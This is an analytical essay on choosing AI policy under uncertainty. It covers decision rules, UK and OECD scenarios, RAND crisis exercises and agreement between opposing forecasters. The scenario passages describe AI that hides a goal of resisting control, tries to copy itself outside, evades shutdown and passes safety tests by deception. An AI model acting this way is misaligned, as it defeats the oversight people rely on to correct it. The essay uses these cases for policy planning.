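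Another reader objected that the "inaction" row of the table is harder to define for AI than for asteroids. It is clear what happens if nobody does anything about an asteroid, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable even without a policy, because customers want products that follow instructions. People who disagree about how far companies would go on their own will disagree about what the zero baseline represents, and so about whether a policy improves on it.

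### Choosing without probabilities

The most cautious of the well-known rules is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied. The government finds the worst result that each policy can have, and chooses the policy whose worst result is best:

choose *x* to maximise min *D*(*x*, *s*) over all *s*.

The worst results are −4 for restricting access, −6 for spreading it, +1 for common measures and 0 for inaction. A government that follows the maximin rule, which selects the policy with the best worst result, therefore adopts common measures.

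This depends on measuring each policy relative to inaction. Suppose the government instead scores how well the world is doing, and that without any policy the score would be −100 under takeoff, −10 under misuse and 0 under slow progress. Takeoff is then the worst case under every policy, with a score of −90 if the government restricts access, −97 if it adopts common measures and −106 if it spreads access, so maximin now favours restriction. The policies have the same effects as before, but misuse and slow progress no longer affect the choice.

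Legal arguments for precaution often resemble this second version. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and concludes that the worst case would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the danger. Sunstein softens the rule by adding that governments should choose the cheapest effective methods. Pure maximin can give perverse results. If a misaligned superintelligence would defeat every policy almost equally, a government following maximin would pick whichever policy does slightly better in that case, even if it does much worse in other scenarios.

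The American statistician Leonard Savage criticised this pessimism in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of a book by Wald. The rule that grew out of the review is minimax regret. Regret is the gap, in a given scenario, between what a policy achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved:

*R*(*x*, *s*) = max *D*(*y*, *s*) over all options *y*, minus *D*(*x*, *s*).

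The government then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If misuse becomes widespread, the best policy gains 8 and restricting access loses 3, so restricting access has a regret of 11, its largest in any scenario. The largest regret is 16 for spreading access (in a takeoff), 7 for common measures and 10 for inaction, so common measures are again the choice. How bad each scenario would be without a policy doesn't affect regret, because that amount cancels out in the subtraction.

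*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) compares minimising the worst cost with minimising the largest regret on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest regret gave a slightly lower average cost, 0.329 against 0.343. Britain's National Grid has used this rule, minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret" to help decide each year which reinforcements of the electricity network to begin. A fixed procedure appeals to public bodies partly because it protects them from suspicions of favouring particular firms.

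Minimax regret still depends heavily on the judgement of whoever fills in the table. Suppose someone argues that restricting access in a takeoff is worth 100 points, not 10, because it would prevent extinction. The regret of common measures in that scenario then rises from 7 to 97, and the rule's recommendation changes to restricting access. Any value above 14 would change the result. A sceptic couldn't object that the scenario is very improbable, as they could under expected value, because minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. People who object to Pascal's wager therefore have even more reason to object to minimax regret when one of the scenarios is human extinction.

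Savage still took such rules seriously for decisions made by groups. He thought an individual always has some beliefs about how likely things are and can act on them. But members of a group that has to act together hold different beliefs, and they may have no good reason to give one member's priority. The people who make AI policy are in much the same position.

He later showed that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency must choose as if maximising expected value (strictly, expected utility) with some set of probabilities. This is the formal version of the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. But minimax rules don't meet those standards, and Anderson and Zachary give an example where the minimax choice matches no set of probabilities. It costs 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios, while one rival costs 0, 5 and 2 and the other costs 5, 0 and 0. The minimax choice has the lowest worst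 cost, but for any probabilities, one of the rivals has a lower average cost. So not every choice implies probabilities. A government that uses minimax regret can avoid implying any, but it will sometimes choose a policy that no forecaster, optimistic or pessimistic, would recommend.

### Adding a scenario

Common measures beat inaction in all three scenarios so far, and they rank first under both maximin and minimax regret. Now suppose an official points out a fourth scenario, in which the information companies must disclose under the common measures helps foreign rivals catch up. Restricting access gains 2 points in this scenario, spreading access loses 2, and common measures lose 1.

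| Policy | Payoff if disclosure helps rivals | Worst payoff, before and after | Largest regret, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | +2 | −4, −4 | 11, 11 |
| Spread access | −2 | −6, −6 | 16, 16 |
| Common measures | −1 | +1, −1 | 7, 7 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Common measures are no longer a no-regret policy, since they now do worse than inaction in one scenario. A government that follows the maximin rule should do nothing, because inaction is the only option that never loses anything. A government that minimises its largest regret should still adopt common measures, because their regret in the new scenario is only 3.

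Maximin looks too cautious here. Common measures gain at least 1 point in each of the three original scenarios and lose 1 in the new one, so their expected value stays above zero as long as the new scenario is less likely than the other three combined. A government that prefers inaction gives up those gains to avoid losing 1 point in a scenario it may consider unlikely. Under Robin Hanson's looser standard, which allows small losses in exchange for large gains, the government would keep the common measures.

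Almost any policy does some harm in some imaginable scenario, so whether a policy counts as "no-regret" may depend as much on where the analysts stopped listing scenarios as on the policy itself. Decision theory has no formula for how long the list should be, and Dominitz and Manski describe errors in both directions. If the list is too short, a decision maker will discard options that deserve attention, as the government would have discarded inaction above. If it includes possibilities that the evidence already rules out, the decision maker is ignoring real knowledge, and hardly any option will dominate another.

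All the rules in this section need a table, which can include only scenarios that people have thought of. For AI, that list will probably be incomplete however hard people work on it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves "radical uncertainty", where people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, makes a similar case about AI in the public sector, where officials may not know all their options or where the problem begins and ends.

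### Adding an option

Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option the government rejects can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose that, in the first three scenarios, someone proposes a worldwide halt to AI development, which would gain 20 points in a takeoff and lose 10 in each of the other two. The halt's largest regret is 18, so the government rejects it. But the best possible result in a takeoff is now 20, which raises the largest regret of common measures from 7 to 17. The largest regret of restricting access is still 11, so the government now chooses that instead of common measures, although neither policy has changed.

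Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds a suitable extra option. They warn that firms bidding for projects could game a planning process this way. In AI policy, a lobbyist who wanted licences could propose a total ban, expecting it to be rejected, in order to make licences the minimax-regret choice. Expected value and maximin don't have this flaw, because under those rules each policy's score depends only on its own payoffs.

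If the government could choose any degree of strictness between spreading and restricting access, and the effects changed in proportion, it would minimise its largest regret by going 59% of the way towards full restriction. Its largest regret would then be about 6.5, slightly less than the 7 for common measures. The calculation assumes that such a compromise would work, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

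The government could delete the slow-progress scenario and still get 59%. This is an example of another result from Anderson and Zachary: under fairly general conditions, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice when planners have *n* quantities to set. If a ministry considered twenty scenarios when deciding how strict to make a single rule, at most two of them would determine its choice. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often replace them with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

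Governments also have to decide whether to judge measures one at a time or as a package. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two identical projects costs 3 if it goes ahead and scenario A occurs, and 4 if it does not go ahead and scenario B occurs. A planner who considers each project separately approves both, because going ahead costs at most 3 and not going ahead could cost 4. A planner who considers them together approves only one, because doing both could cost 6 and doing neither could cost 8, while doing one costs at most 4. So under either maximin or minimax regret, a legislature that votes on AI measures one at a time may pass a different set from one that votes on a whole bill.

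Planners who can't agree on a single probability can avoid some of these extremes by agreeing on a range that excludes unreasonable values. If they accept that takeoff has a probability between 10% and 50%, and that the other two scenarios are equally likely, the lowest expected value in that range is −2.15 for restricting access, −0.25 for spreading it and 2.1 for common measures, so common measures are the safest choice. If the agreed range is 0% to 20%, spreading access is safest, with a lowest expected value of 3.2, against 2 for common measures.

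### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust Decision Making (RDM) replaces the short table with a large number of computer-generated futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, written for the research organisation RAND in 2003, with sustainable development as their example. They asked which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, without trying to predict which one would occur.

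An RDM study starts from a proposed policy. The people involved agree on what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they are unsure about, and analysts build a model that connects these. The analysts then run the policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for what the cases where it fails have in common, often with an algorithm that searches for a short description of them. For common measures, the description might be "fails if takeoff comes within three years and most companies ignore the reporting rules." The participants can then change the policy to address that weakness and test it again.

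Analysts who use RDM can define success in several ways. A common one is to set a tolerance *t* and, for each policy, count the futures in which the regret stays within it:

share of successes = (number of futures *f* with *R*(*x*, *f*) ≤ *t*) / (number of all futures).

This gives less weight to the single worst case than minimax regret does, but the result depends on the tolerance *t*. In the original table, only common measures pass in all three scenarios when *t* is 7. When *t* is 4, they pass only under slow progress, while spreading access passes under both misuse and slow progress. People who would rather avoid a disaster would set *t* differently from those who want a good result most of the time.

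An early application compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, a combination of both, and no action. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and how quickly news of a technology spreads between firms. The analysts kept 1,611 sets of inputs that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Across these sets, projected emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination of tax and subsidies was robust whether judged by minimax regret or by the share of futures in which its regret was low.

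Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds can bring probabilities back in unnoticed. If analysts generate 900 futures with slow progress and 100 with a takeoff, a policy that works whenever progress is slow but fails in a takeoff succeeds in 90% of them. A reader could easily mistake this for a 90% chance of success, but the figure only reflects how the analysts chose their futures. A description of where the policy fails is usually more informative than the percentage, and people can use it even if they disagree about the odds.

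### How much have these methods been used on AI policy?

Researchers have rarely applied Robust Decision Making (RDM) to AI policy. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where its researchers help decision makers with RDM, but does not mention AI. A blogger proposing a consultancy to fill this gap wrote in *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* that they knew of nobody doing this kind of computer modelling for AI governance. The post cites research from 2026, so its account is recent. Think tanks have modelled AI scenarios, but in the blogger's view mostly to illustrate a risk or argue for a particular solution.

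Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also recommends RDM, for the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Mengesha thinks that planning around a forecast fails in one of two ways under deep uncertainty. Either the parties can't agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they agree and are unprepared when the forecast is wrong. The paper doesn't test any policy with RDM. Its own proposal is a public registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies state in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios, which they could do without agreeing on how likely the scenarios are.

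The scarcity is probably partly due to the lack of a good enough model. The climate analysts could discard any set of assumptions that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic data, but there is no comparable record of how licences affect the misuse of AI, or of how access to models affects the chance of a takeoff. A computer can still generate ten thousand futures from guesses about these relationships, but the results may look more rigorous than the guesses justify. The blogger also warns that if the approach succeeds, think tanks that now make different mistakes might all adopt versions of the same model and then tend to be wrong at the same time.

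## How do governments plan when they cannot say which scenario is coming?

Robust Decision Making requires testing policies in thousands of computer-generated futures, and nobody has a good enough model to do this for AI. Some governments use a simpler method, in which officials write a handful of detailed scenarios and discuss how a policy would fare in each. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, June 2026) describes five versions of 2030 so that any department can test its plans against them.

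The scenarios give no probabilities. They also leave out anything the British government might do in response, because a scenario that already included a new law couldn't be used to see what the law changes. They therefore correspond to the "inaction" row of a decision table, with descriptions in place of numbers. Other countries do act in the scenarios. In one, a partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls access to the most advanced AI.

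### From 32 futures to five

The method dates from 2023, when the Government Office for Science wrote a first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that the team started with 27 things nobody could predict and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. For each, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes, such as AI that large companies control and AI that anyone can run. This gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were incoherent or particularly implausible, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

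The experts chose the five current scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, so having two slow-progress scenarios among them doesn't make slow progress 40% likely. A policy that holds up in all five might still fail in one of the eight futures the experts voted out.

The 2023 exercise also named three "low regret" areas for policy: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and working more closely with other countries. These are aims more than policies. Teaching more people AI skills may help in every scenario, but that doesn't show that a particular training programme would be worth its cost in all of them.

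For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept most of the framework but rewrote the evidence and the scenario narratives. It treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six. The 2023 team deliberately left out any largely benign future, so the new set includes a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth.

### Five versions of 2030

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of the scale are the plausible limits for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in mid-2026. Whether a high score is good depends on the uncertainty. For example, a 5 for security means AI is at its safest, while a 5 for labour displacement means it replaces the most workers.

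| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because of limits in computing power, data and current model designs. AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work, and organisations give it little freedom to act alone. AI shares fall in 2028, which weakens the economy for a while. Defences generally keep up with AI-enabled attacks.

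In the Open Frontier scenario, far more people have AI, though it is no more capable. Businesses switch to cheap open-weight models, and Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. Criminals and states use AI to automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take a person a month. Dangerous incidents have pushed developers to make their systems safer and allied countries to agree on standards. People still review most of the work, companies use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable.

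In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is just as capable, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. Firms automate most jobs people can do remotely. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI research is automated, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. During training, the leading American system picked up a goal of resisting human control. It hides this goal and already runs critical systems.

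Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so an official can compare the scenarios within each pair to see how much depends on factors other than AI capability. However, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4, so none combines rapid technical progress with slow adoption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect that combination, and the Government Office for Science acknowledges that it is possible.

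The 2026 set also lacks a scenario in which very capable AI is widely available. The 2023 set had one, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for both capability and access and 1 for safety. In Take-Off, by contrast, leading developers have stopped publishing their weights. If Chinese companies kept publishing models a few months behind the frontier during a takeoff, governments would face severe misuse and severe misalignment at once, and none of the five scenarios would have prepared them for it.

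Timing is a third gap. Take-Off reaches superhuman AI about two years later than *AI 2027* does. A testing institute that opened in 2028 would be in time for all five British scenarios but too late for *AI 2027*.

### What the security score hides

The security axis combines whether AI systems act as their operators intend, whether people can control them, whether anybody can understand their reasoning, and how much harm malicious users do. The first three mostly concern misalignment and the fourth concerns misuse. In 2023 the office kept the two separate, listing misuse under the use of AI and reserving the safety axis for the systems themselves.

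The main danger in Open Frontier is people who use obedient AI to attack others, while in Take-Off it is an AI system that deceives the people in charge of it. The security scores, 2 for Open Frontier and 1 for Take-Off, don't show this difference and make the two look like milder and more serious cases of the same problem. Criminals find it harder to get help from AI in Take-Off, because developers guard the weights and the leading systems resist attempts to trick them. Giving defenders wide access to the best AI would therefore help in Open Frontier but do harm in Take-Off.

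Combining misuse and misalignment in one security score can also hide a policy's effects. For example, letting models read more of their users' data could reduce one danger and increase the other while the score stayed the same. One part of the score can mask the other, as in the Transformation Economy scenario, which scores 4 even though serious misuse persists, presumably because its AI systems mostly behave as intended.

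The written scenarios distinguish misuse from misalignment more clearly than the scores do, and they show where the two overlap. Open Frontier includes a few rogue systems that have gathered resources and evaded shutdown. In Take-Off, bad actors could cause critical harm even if the misaligned system does not. To compare policies on both dangers, officials could give each scenario one security score for misuse and another for misalignment.

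### Testing models before release in three futures

Government testing before release is a useful policy to check against the scenarios because it is meant to catch both misuse and misalignment. Testers can check whether a model would help a criminal break into a network and whether it deceives its operators. Britain already has an institute that does such work. *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, contrasts Britain with the European Union, which lacks access to one of the most capable hacking models.

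*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models. The White House did not release the document or say what the tests would measure or when they would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later confirmed that the framework was still unpublished.

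Suppose Britain went further and banned companies from releasing a frontier model in the country until a government institute had tested it for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. The Government Office for Science recommends that officials ask whether a policy still works in each scenario, where it fails and what they would have to change. The office does not apply these questions to testing before release, so the answers here are an illustration, not its findings.

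In Slow Burn, the testers would find little reason to hold a model back. Many of the remaining harms come from how people use AI after release, such as when an agent deletes somebody's emails or a hostile state sends thousands of agents to talk to voters before an election. Testing the model alone could easily miss both. The tests would also delay companies facing growing price competition from China. The main benefit would be practice. The office warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough, and an institute with years of experience would be better placed to respond. But a finance minister might well cut the budget of an institute that kept reporting good news. Slow Burn therefore suggests making the tests cheap and quick, with funding that doesn't depend on alarming results.

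In Open Frontier, testers would find many dangers but could do little to control them, so testing would be more useful for warning people than for blocking releases. Many companies in several countries release models of similar ability, and Western rules have little influence on Chinese developers. If Britain blocked a model, criminals could download it from abroad. Because users can remove a model's safeguards, testers would need to measure what it can do without them. They would also need to test foreign models whose makers never asked for approval, and warn hospitals and power companies in time for them to repair their systems. The British and American institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that governments can test a Chinese open-weight model.

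In Take-Off, the tests would come too late. The most capable AI already controls critical systems before the public can use it, and a leaked memo suggests that it has tried to copy itself to an outside server. The British testers would also depend on the United States, which gives its closest intelligence allies limited access several months after it starts using a system itself. The AI would probably pass the tests, because it is so good at deception that each incident looks isolated and each repair appears to work. Officials who took this as proof of safety might give it even more control, and the tests would then have made things worse. To be useful here, the tests would have to take place before anybody let the AI run anything important, and a pass could not count as permission to do so. Testers could focus on the AI's abilities instead of its apparent goals, although a deceptive system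 might hide its abilities too.

Compared with inaction, the policy has roughly no effect in Slow Burn, a positive effect in Open Frontier if the results reach defenders, and possibly a negative effect in Take-Off. In its simplest form, then, it is not robust. The changes that would improve it are mostly compatible, except that in Slow Burn the tests would need to be quick and cheap, while in Take-Off they would need to be slow and allow for the possibility that the model is deceptive. The Government Office for Science lists a similar failure among the shocks departments should prepare for, in which governments and companies agree on checks that fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in all its possible uses.

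Testers can come under pressure from their own government, which may be using the same AI, and none of the three scenarios would reveal this further weakness. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the American testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to one of its offices. If the danger is a government that misuses AI, that government should not be able to control the people who test the AI.

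### Scenarios about capability alone

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has published a narrower set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths that AI capabilities could take. It compares AI with human performance in nine areas, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and estimates how long a task AI could complete by itself. The times in the table are how long a human expert would need for a programming task that AI completes in half of its attempts.

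| Path | Assumption about task length | Programming task in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | It levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster at about 500 knots |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | It keeps doubling at the current rate | 24 days | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years for decades |
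| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an increasing rate |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities either. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but all of them considered a wide range plausible. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and one of its figures was already out of date when it appeared in February 2026. By then, according to the Government Office for Science, AI could complete programming tasks of about 12 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The British set has no scenario in which progress stalls, because even its lowest capability score assumes substantial improvement.

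The OECD's paths help a government check whether a policy would be ready in time. They are less useful for choosing between policies against misuse and misalignment, because they don't specify who controls AI or who causes harm. Slow Burn and Open Frontier would both count as Progress Slows, even though testing before release has very different effects in each.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) builds on the OECD's work with a framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies. The framework is meant to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but it leaves out the possibility that progress stalls. Unlike the British security axis, it separates malicious use from malfunctions, and both from wider effects such as job losses and concentrated power.

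The framework has six parts. A public body would monitor what AI can do, and classify each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether mistakes can be reversed. It would decide in advance which events trigger stricter controls, and combine several safeguards in case one fails. It would also redesign its procedures so that somebody is responsible for each decision, and review the arrangements every three or six months.

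The question about reversing mistakes is especially useful because the answer depends less on the scenario. Whether AI progress is fast or slow, a tax office can correct a wrongly flagged return, but a court can't give back months spent in prison. The framework is a reasonable list of precautions, but Xavier acknowledges that the paper doesn't test it empirically, and nobody has shown that public bodies that follow it make better decisions.

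### Rehearsing a crisis

In a crisis, officials may not know who is causing the harm or have time to think, as they would with a written scenario. RAND runs two-hour exercises in which participants play senior officials and advise on a fictional emergency. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a game with different groups. In the game, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players first have to respond without knowing who is behind it. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are spreading through networks worldwide.

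The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Misuse and misalignment therefore called for incompatible responses to the same attack, because the players could not threaten China while seeking its close cooperation. A wrong guess could have started a war with a country whose help they needed.

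The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, so the results show what informed people consider sensible more than what a cabinet would do. RAND has also run exercises on misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

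*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on government testing. It describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had funded a fictional model, FlowGPT, that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The officials could not reliably assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Then an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and whatever influence the officials had over the first developer no longer solved the problem. Testers would face the same difficulty in Open Frontier.

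The officials wanted governments to be able to evaluate models independently and to agree beforehand on when an incident becomes a national crisis. Without such a threshold, the officials had spent time debating what was happening instead of responding.

### Have these exercises changed a decision?

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. But it does not name a law, budget or programme that changed as a result.

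Its most detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to find weaknesses in its strategies and identify actions that would hold up in several futures. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used their answers to refine its scenarios. The account doesn't describe any decision that changed as a result.

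The department also assumed that AI would become advanced, so it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This removed both scenarios in which progress slows, including Open Frontier, where frequent cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure. A plan that works in the remaining three might still fail to protect a hospital in a future with weaker AI and more attackers.

The evidence from other countries is no stronger. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios but calls its own findings preliminary. Smith and colleagues list the capabilities and plans their players wanted but don't report what the government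 did about them. Exercises may still have influenced decisions, since officials rarely publish every reason for a choice.

Smith and colleagues think American policy on advanced AI is more likely to develop in response to crises than to be made in advance, and that rehearsals can give officials a plan to use when a crisis comes. The White House's testing framework fits this expectation. Stanciuc notes that it followed within weeks of rogue AI agents breaching several companies. The timing doesn't prove that the breaches prompted the framework, but they are at least as plausible a cause as any rehearsal.

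## Which measures do people with opposed expectations both support?

Another way to find policies that suit several futures is to ask people with different expectations which policies they would support. If someone who expects superintelligence within a few years and someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, want the same law, a government can pass it without deciding which of them is right.

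### A joint essay

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, looks for agreement between the two best-known opposing accounts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days there looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

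Five of the essay's eleven points are about how AI will develop. The authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't come before 2029, but that if it came within a decade, it would not be normal at all.

The other six points concern policy. Both sides want more research on alignment, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and understand its internal workings. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, so they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They differ on how much depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful but expect other controls to help manage the risk. *AI 2027* predicts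 that those controls will work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes superhuman.

All six authors would forbid current AI systems from autonomously controlling nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. A footnote from the *AI 2027* side adds that handing over some important decisions might make sense one day, after rigorous proof that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job, so the ban looks closer to permanent from their side.

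They also agree that the law should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors would evaluate models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers would get stronger legal protection. Governments would hire enough technical experts to follow the industry, evaluate models that matter for national security, and organise defences that AI companies can't provide.

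Both sides also want to prevent rapid progress in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic are openly trying to automate their own research. *AI 2027* expects this to cause an explosion in capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to hold it back. But both sides think that if capabilities did jump, secrecy would prevent anyone outside the company from responding in time, so they want companies to publish capability trends, safety incidents and the rules they try to instil in their models.

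The authors agree that it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, because people benefit from them, learn about their risks and can use them for defence. This view is less expected from people who fear superintelligence. The essay takes no position on licences, open-weight release, export controls or a pause, the measures most likely to divide its authors.

### Agreement without shared reasons

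Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) included a section in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* on why it's hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*. The joint essay doesn't contradict that section, because both sides kept their opposed beliefs about the long run and agreed on what to do in the meantime.

People with opposed expectations can endorse the same measure for different reasons without settling their disagreement about those reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI policy. It recommends such agreements where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon, and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what they have achieved.

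Stix and Maas considered a different split, between researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with much more advanced AI. They argued that both groups could support laws against AI-generated disinformation. The first group wants to protect public debate now, and the second wants a society that can still think clearly when more dangerous systems arrive.

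They also argued that public quarrels weaken a field's influence, because officials start to treat its experts as competing interest groups. A 2003 dispute between Drexler and Smalley, two leading figures in nanotechnology, reduced the field to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

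Incompletely theorized agreements can cover moral disagreements, which may last for generations, but the dispute about AI is mostly about predictions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments of opposing experts and finds that those who argue about existential risk or job losses disagree about what AI will do, not about which outcomes are desirable. Both sides can agree on precautions more easily because they want to avoid the same disasters. However, their agreement may end sooner, because forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong.

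### Measures that recur

Narayanan and Kapoor had already listed measures that they hoped people with very different beliefs could support. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide resilience policies into four groups and call the first three "no regret":

- Protection for the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, which also helps against shocks that have nothing to do with AI.
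- Preparation for later defences and policies, including research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, public education about AI, and more trust among AI researchers.
- Direct protections, including early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reports, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
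- The disputed measures, such as open model releases and wide access to AI for defence, which could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

The joint essay supports much of this hope for the second and third groups. It doesn't mention the press or labour markets, though protecting them seems compatible with the views in *AI 2027*.

The difference between the third and fourth groups is small. Narayanan and Kapoor count incentives for defenders to adopt AI as no-regret, but not efforts to make AI widely available for defence. A government could hardly do much of the first without the second. If many security departments use a misaligned AI, it is dangerous whether they adopted it because of a subsidy or an open release. The "no-regret" label is therefore Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement about each measure, and a reader who fears misalignment could reasonably move some measures to another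 group.

*AI Governance at the Frontier*, a CSET report (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), compares five American proposals from 2023 and 2024 to find common ground. One is OpenAI's account of how it manages the risks of its frontier models. Three civil society groups wrote another, "Zero Trust AI Governance", which concentrates on consumer protection and competition. The others are a paper by 24 scholars, a framework by four US senators, and California's bill SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

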